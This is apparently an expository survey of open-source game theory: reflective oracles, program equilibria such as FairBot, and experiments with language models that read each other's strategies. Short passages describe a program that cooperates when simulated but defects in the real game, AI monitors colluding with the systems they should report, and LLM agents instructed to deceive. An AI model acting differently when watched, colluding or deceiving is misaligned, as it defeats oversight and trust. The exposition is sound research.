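A reflective oracle gives agents consistent forecasts of each other and supplies the missing randomness. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question for any program that consults it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

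Each question names a program T, an input and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, run on that input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T can toss coins, and it can consult the same oracle. The oracle has to follow two rules:

1. If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
2. If T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability. For instance, suppose T outputs 1 in 50 percent of runs, outputs 0 in 20 percent and never stops in the other 30 percent. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.5 and no if p is above 0.8. If p is from 0.5 to 0.8, it may give either answer. If T always stops, the oracle has this freedom only when p equals the probability that T outputs 1.

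This small freedom defeats diagonalization. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the first rule would force r to be 1. If r were above 1/2, the second rule would force r to be 0. So r must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither rule applies, so the oracle can answer at random.

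The program can't get around this by repeating its question to test whether the answers are random. Suppose it asks the same question 100 times, outputs 0 if every answer is yes, and outputs 1 otherwise. It then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r^100. The rules again require this to be exactly 1/2, so r is about 0.993. This value already accounts for the test, and every answer is yes in half of all runs, while at least one is no in the other half.

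Legg's evader succeeded because it could calculate the predictor's probabilities and give a definite answer when they were equal. A program with a reflective oracle can estimate any probability to any precision by querying the oracle at successive values of p and halving the range each time. But it can't confirm that a probability is exactly 1/2, because at that value the oracle's answers are random.

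The oracle also can't be used to solve the halting problem, although it answers questions about what programs output. When a program might run forever, the oracle can answer as if the program had produced some output. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

### Putting both agents on each other's lists

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 if the first action is better, below 1/2 if the second is better, and exactly 1/2 if they are equally good. It then asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2 and takes the first action if the answer is yes.

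In one round of matching pennies, the matcher's program can output 1 with probability e, the probability that the evader plays heads. The evader's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − m, where m is the probability that the matcher plays heads. By the argument about best replies, e and m must both be 1/2. Each player asks the oracle only for its best action, and the oracle breaks the tie by answering at random. Both players therefore play heads half the time, and each is right about the other.

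To solve the grain-of-truth problem, Leike and colleagues give every agent a list of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. The construction has three steps:

1. Some programs on the list occasionally run forever. The oracle assigns the missing probability to one action or another, so that every program becomes a proper strategy.
2. The agent takes a weighted average over the list, for example with the weight 2^(−K(T)) for program T, as in Solomonoff's method. A program with access to the oracle can compute this average.
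3. A program with access to the oracle can also find a best reply to the average, by the method for choosing between two actions.

The resulting agent is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it is on the list, along with every computable strategy. If two such agents meet, each assigns positive probability to the other's strategy.

The 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote it, say that it did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly. Their own paper fills this gap and proves that in a computable, infinitely repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian agents of this kind eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, if the agents care mostly about the current round, both come to play heads about half the time.

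The impossibility theorems don't apply here because the oracle breaks their conditions. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy that violates purity. It uses a list of programs that includes every deterministic strategy. In round t, it queries the oracle for what the tth program will do and does the opposite, so it disagrees with every deterministic strategy in at least one round.

Foster and Young's argument fails for two reasons. Programs with access to the oracle can compute only countably many strategies and payoffs, so nobody can add an arbitrary real number to a payoff. The oracle also influences the agents' beliefs through how it handles programs that run forever, so it can make two actions exactly equal in value. This is a valid but rather artificial way around the theorem, because the oracle creates the ties that Foster and Young showed would almost never arise by themselves.

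### When the agents don't know the game

A grain of truth guarantees that an agent learns to predict what happens while it follows its strategy, but not what would have happened otherwise. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two Bayesian agents who play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The matcher repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the evader always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds.

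Either agent could win every round against the other's routine, the matcher by always playing heads and the evader by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a prior under which any departure from its own routine will very probably lead to zero reward forever. Since the routine earns some reward, neither agent ever departs from it, so neither sees evidence against this belief. Each learns to predict its rewards correctly, yet play never approaches a Nash equilibrium.

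Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to correct an overly pessimistic prior. When agents use Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle, they converge to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know at first that other players exist. For any ε > 0, the probability that an agent's strategy earns within ε of the best possible payoff approaches 1.

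### How close a program can come

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, an agent could calculate how likely the oracle is to answer yes to a question about that agent, and then give the less likely output with certainty. That would recreate Legg's evader, and no answer from the oracle would be consistent.

Leike and colleagues nevertheless prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can compute a series of approximations that converge to it. At stage k, the program assigns answer probabilities to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those questions for k steps each and checks whether their outputs so far contradict the answers. If they don't, it extends the answers to stage k + 1. If no extension works, it goes back and tries a different set. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the program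 revises each answer only finitely often, though in general nobody can tell whether a given revision is the last.

A program of fixed length converges on the oracle and on the strategies that use it, so the two agents don't lack storage, and neither does an agent trying to compute the digits of Ω. But an agent that stops this program after a million stages is an ordinary program, and an evader can defeat it. Wyeth and colleagues show that all their results, including convergence in unknown games, hold for limit-computable strategies. The agents can therefore be approximated, but these results give no bound on how long an adequate approximation takes.

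The agents must also share one oracle, because different reflective oracles can settle the same ties differently. In the version of the game where both players win if the coins match, heads-heads and tails-tails are both consistent, so A's oracle might select the first and B's the second. A then plays heads and expects heads from B, while B plays tails and expects tails from A. Both predictions are wrong, although each oracle is consistent. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

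### Predicting oneself along with the others

The agents described so far predict everything except their own decisions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that predict their own future actions as well as their observations, and update both predictions together. These agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which contains the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents.

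If agent A finds itself cooperating, it has evidence about how a similar agent B will behave. A prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions makes such similarity more likely. For example, two agents with incompressible source codes that share a 2,000-bit module take 2,000 fewer bits to describe together than two unrelated agents of the same size. If the prior weights each universe by 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the similar pair starts with 2^2000 times as much weight, other things being equal. Meulemans and colleagues prove in general that this kind of prior makes an agent expect some mutual information between its own policy and its environment.

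Meulemans and colleagues call mutual prediction consistent if it resolves the regress "I predict you, while you predict me, while I predict you". Their agents achieve this when the true universe is among their hypotheses, which is the grain-of-truth condition again. The predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning and changing. To meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues give the agents a list of hypotheses that includes all computable universes, and use reflective oracles to include universes that contain other agents of the same kind. The idealized agents are therefore uncomputable, like those of Leike and colleagues.

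Convergence here leads to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma can both cooperate, since each expects the other to make the same choice. This is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium offers, because an agent may still have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes.

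### Agreement after a short conversation

Two agents that can talk to each other can bring their estimates together without an oracle or a full exchange of source code. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. Each knows n bits that the other may not know. They want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a third agent will cooperate.

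They take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what the other says. Aaronson proves that after at most

1/(δε²)

messages, their estimates differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If they want to be within 0.1 of each other with a probability of 90 percent, 1,000 messages are enough. For a difference of at most 1/4 with a probability of 75 percent, 64 are enough. The number n does not appear in the bound, so it makes no difference whether each agent knows a thousand bits or a trillion.

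The proof depends on the fact that once Alice has announced her estimate, that estimate is also her best forecast of Bob's next one. Suppose Bob thinks something has a 5 percent chance of happening, and Alice says 90 percent. Bob may move to 85 or 95 percent, depending on what else he knows, but Alice should expect him to move to 90 on average. If she expected anything else, she would be expecting to learn that her estimate was off in a particular direction, and she should already have corrected it.

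Bob's new estimate is therefore Alice's estimate plus a correction that averages zero from her point of view, so the average square of his estimate exceeds the average square of hers by exactly the average square of the correction. Whenever the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is more than δε². The average square of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

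In this protocol, the messages are real numbers, which could take many bits each. Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. Both agents work out what an onlooker who had heard only the conversation would estimate. Each then says whether its own estimate is much higher, much lower or about the same. The proof's limit on the number of messages, 3072/(δε²), is still independent of n, though Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about three million. Two agents with 1,000 bits each would do better to exchange everything they know, which takes 2,000 bits. The guarantee is useful when the agents know far more than they could convey in the conversation.

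Agents can often reach approximate agreement with much less communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number between 0 and 1 with a million binary digits, and want to estimate the average of the two. If each sends the other the first six digits, 12 bits in total, their estimates will differ by less than 0.01. Aaronson uses a similar example to prove that, for some problems, each agent must send at least on the order of log(1/ε) bits for their estimates to agree within ε. If each agent holds n bits, they may have to exchange all 2n to agree exactly in every case.

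The result extends to larger groups. If N agents send messages over a network in which any agent can reach any other in at most d steps, on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

However, the agents can agree without being right. The probability 1 − δ comes from their shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, they may agree on a false estimate or fail to agree. The theorem also covers only the quantity they discuss, so after 64 messages about a third agent, Alice may still know almost nothing about the rest of Bob's source code.

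The calculations are a more serious obstacle than the messages. If each agent has n bits, an ideal Bayesian has to average over up to 2^(2n) combinations of what the agents know. Aaronson shows that agents can imitate ideal Bayesians by sampling possible states and adding a little random noise to their messages. The noise keeps small errors from deciding which message an agent sends. The number of samples doesn't depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, this is exponential in a billion, so Aaronson does not consider the procedure practical.

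Aaronson also raises a puzzle similar to the argument from complexity. Alice has to consider the possible states of Bob's brain to interpret his messages. If each brain holds n bits, wouldn't she need more than n bits to do this? He leaves the question open but says that only a tiny part of each brain is probably relevant to the topic.

The recursion theorem solves part of the problem by letting Alice and Bob each know the rule the other uses to form estimates, which takes a fixed number of bits. Alice still needs working memory to consider Bob's states. Suppose she has 1,000 bits of memory, and the topic involves 300 bits of her knowledge and 300 bits of Bob's. If the rest of her memory is free, she has enough to go through Bob's 2^300 possible states one at a time, reusing the same 300 bits for each, although this would take far more time than she has.

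## What can agents achieve with each other's code without predicting everything?

Two agents can cooperate without predicting each other's whole behaviour. Each needs to know only how the other will act in the situation they share. An agent can learn this from the other's source code in several ways, and even a prediction that is wrong a quarter of the time can be enough.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

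In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Your points depend on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Since defecting always earns more, two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

Suppose each player submits a program, which reads the other program's source code and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and worked out which payoffs such equilibria can produce. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, they can produce any payoffs the players can bring about, provided each player gets at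 least the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so a program equilibrium can give both players 3. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares the other program's source code with its own, which it can obtain by the recursion theorem. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to work from the 1980s. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

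CliqueBot doesn't have to run the other program or understand it. Both copies could contain a million lines for other situations, and neither would have to work out what those lines do.

But if someone adds a comment to one of the copies, both will defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs that defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. CliqueBot could carry a list of other texts to cooperate with, but the list would cover only programs its builder had thought of.

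### Cooperating after finding a proof

FairBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues discuss, cooperates if it can prove in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to start another regress. It follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if S proves "if P is provable in S, then P is true", then S proves P.

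The standard proof uses a sentence L that reads "If L is provable, then P." Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can use its own source code.

1. Suppose L is provable. S can check the proof, so S also proves that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and S can carry out this reasoning itself.
2. By assumption, S proves that if P is provable, then P is true. So S proves "if L is provable, then P".
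3. This is the sentence L, so S has proved L.
4. S can check that proof too, so it proves that L is provable. By step 2, it then proves P.

To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From their source code, the first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable.
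2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, both programs cooperate, which makes "A and B" true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2, because it follows from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. It doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. Each proves one theorem about one of the other's moves, and may prove nothing about what the other would do against a third program.

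### How a search for proofs can fail

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 points when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. To prove the second condition for FairBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search for a proof would fail, and no proof in arithmetic can show that without assuming that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot may therefore use that assumption in its second proof. It cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

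A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but it can search all those up to some length k and defect if none is suitable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs, with results checked in Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Löb's theorem has a version for bounded searches, so two bounded FairBots also cooperate if k is large enough. The argument shows that such a k exists but doesn't give its value. A blind search is also impractically slow, because with an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10^130 texts of 100 symbols to check.

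A bounded FairBot can also fail to prove that another program will cooperate with it, even when this is true. In a variant of an example from Duclaux and colleagues, the other program is an evader that acts against proofs instead of predictions. It searches all proofs up to length k for one that it will cooperate with FairBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so it finds none and cooperates. FairBot runs the same search, also finds none, and defects.

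A program that trusts others until it has a reason not to can still fail to cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose a program searches for a proof that the other will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program defect against each other. The proof is the one that shows two copies of FairBot cooperate, with the two moves exchanged.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same search limit. In their proof system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs search for statements that differ only by this exchange, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that the other program cooperates when it actually defects, so both must fail. FairBot then defects and gets 5,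 while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

Such results are easy to get wrong. An earlier paper claimed that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects" would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the first program defects against everyone once its search limit is large enough. If it proved the sentence, it would defect, making the sentence true because the "if" part would be false. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof.

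It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the outputs of some programs. Cooper and colleagues mention large neural networks as an example.

### Simulating the other program

A program can also determine the other program's move by running it. If both programs do this before every move, neither halts. The ε-grounded FairBot in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by cooperating outright with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move.

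When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. But each level has a probability ε of ending the chain. If we count the original program as the first level, the chance of more than n levels is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The average number of levels is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

For ε = 0.1, the simulations go 10 levels deep on average, and the chance of more than 50 levels is about half a percent. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one below, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with each simulation playing the role of the previous round in a repeated game.

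Because it sometimes cooperates outright, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 averages 0.9 points instead of 1 against a program that always defects. The defector averages 1.4, which is still less than the 3 points it could get by cooperating. With the payoffs above, two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. If ε were 0.4, a program that cooperated at random in five out of six cases would earn slightly more than 3. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces FairBot's loss against a defector to 0.01 points but increases the average number of levels to 100. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long running times as a weakness of this design.

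An ε-grounded FairBot learns only the result of one run of the other program. If that program chooses randomly, its real move may differ from the simulated one. The design also works only if a program can't tell whether it is in a simulation. A program that could tell, for instance by checking a clock, could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

On the other hand, this FairBot doesn't need to understand the other player's code, and the other player doesn't have to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based one also cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium.

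### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and the number of simulations can grow exponentially. Suppose each program simulates both others with probability 0.9 and otherwise cooperates outright. One run then leads to 1.8 new runs on average, those lead to 3.24, and the tenth generation has about 357. Let h be the probability that such a program halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations halt, so h = 0.1 + 0.9h². The relevant solution is h = 1/9, so the program would run forever in eight out of nine cases.

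An agent can avoid this problem by simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, but then it may not be able to tell whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates. If player 2 defects, it ends up with less (5) only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also defects. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for defecting.

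Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines the number of levels of simulation. Each program passes on the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so the programs it simulates have fewer levels left and the process must end. Every program can then simulate all the others at several levels and check which defected first. Such programs can achieve any payoffs that Tennenholtz's result allows, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely on simulation can't achieve all of those payoffs without a shared sequence, although they can still sustain cooperation in this example.

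### How accurate a prediction has to be

Suppose the other program predicts your program's move and copies its prediction, and that it is right with probability p whichever program you submit. If your program cooperates, you get 3 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, which is 3p on average. If your program defects, you get 1 when the prediction is right and 5 when it is wrong, which is 5 − 4p on average. Cooperating is better if

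3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7.

An accuracy of about 71.4 percent is therefore the break-even point. With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 that Duclaux and colleagues use, it is 2/3. (This gives you a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't give the other player one. If your program always cooperated, the other player would do better by always defecting. In a cooperative equilibrium, both programs' moves have to depend on the other program.)

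The predictor must be accurate about defectors as well as cooperators. In a population where 95 percent cooperate, a predictor that always predicts cooperation is right 95 percent of the time, but it gives nobody a reason to cooperate. If the predictor recognizes cooperators with probability c and defectors with probability d, cooperating is better when 3c + 4d > 5. A predictor that recognizes every cooperator therefore has to recognize more than half of the defectors.

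A model can reach the break-even accuracy with far fewer bits than the agent has. Suppose the coin-toss agent cooperates when its table entry is yes. A model with an error rate of 2/7 over the agent's 1,000 situations needs at least about 137 bits by the error-size bound, ignoring logarithmic terms. Storing some answers and guessing the rest would take about 429 bits.

A 137-bit model is wrong in about 286 situations, so it is right with probability 5/7 if the agents meet in a situation chosen at random. If they always meet in the same situation, the model may be wrong every time, even though one bit would be enough to store the right answer.

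### Knowing the wrong facts

An agent may know a lot about another without knowing anything that helps them cooperate. Suppose A tests B's program on 1,000 inputs before the game, and the game is not one of those inputs. B's builder can change the program's move in the game without changing any of the test results, so A cannot make its own move depend on B's.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both players can always switch to any move without changing what the other observes, and neither randomizes over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the game without source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

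They also tested how much the players need to know, using eight simple programs including bounded versions of FairBot and its trusting counterpart. Each program receives a signal that partly reveals which of the eight it faces. It cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with.

When programs required a probability of at least 0.8, signals based on behaviour had a sharp threshold. If the signals removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the other program, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up cooperating. When programs required a probability of only 0.5, removing 14 percent of the uncertainty was enough. When they required certainty, they had to identify the other program exactly.

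These numbers depend on the choice of programs. Some also depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If that assumption is wrong, enough transparency still leads to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that cooperation isn't always desirable. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, cooperation between them is collusion, and limiting what they know about each other may help prevent it.

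### When simulation costs money

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In the main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the company has instructed the AI to cooperate, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it has instructed the AI to defect, she loses all her savings and the company gets $150,000. Alice can first pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do.

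Without simulation, Alice expects the company to defect and keeps her money in the bank. That remains an equilibrium with simulation, but there is now a better one:

- **The company defects 7 percent of the time.** Blind trust then costs Alice $7,000 on average in lost savings, the same as the simulation, so she is willing to do either.
- **Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly otherwise.** Defecting then earns the company $150,000 with probability 1/6, or $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

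Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the price of simulation falls to $1,000, the company defects less often, only 1 percent of the time, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. Above $20,000, simulation costs too much to support any cooperation.

In other games, the option to simulate can be harmful. In a zero-sum game, it can help only the player who simulates. If cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy, the option can hurt both players.

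Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation reveals the AI's actual move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers players who can randomize in ways the simulator can't predict. This can change the payoffs greatly. Suppose simulation is free but shows Alice only the probability that the AI will defect. She does better by trusting the AI whenever that probability is below 20 percent, so the company can set the probability just below 20 percent and earn almost $50,000 on average, while Alice gains almost nothing.

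### Language models that read each other's programs

In a 2013 tournament, Prisoner's Dilemma programs received each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models can now do some of this analysis. In the paper's game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them.

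Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's moves from its code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 percent when random strings also replaced all variable and function names. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

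These accuracies are above 5/7, but that alone doesn't show that the models could sustain cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report only overall accuracy, without separate figures for cooperators and defectors. The programs also came from a public library, and their authors had no reason to mislead a model that read them.

In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each agent then read its opponent's program, saw the results and wrote a new program, until it had written ten. Some agents had instructions to maximize their points, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

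The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less later. The agents still responded to each other, but mostly by rewriting their programs between matches. Another language model judged that only 9.9 percent of the later programs, across this game and a second one, showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the other's past moves.

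Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist. In the other game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents that simply maximized their points displaced both types.
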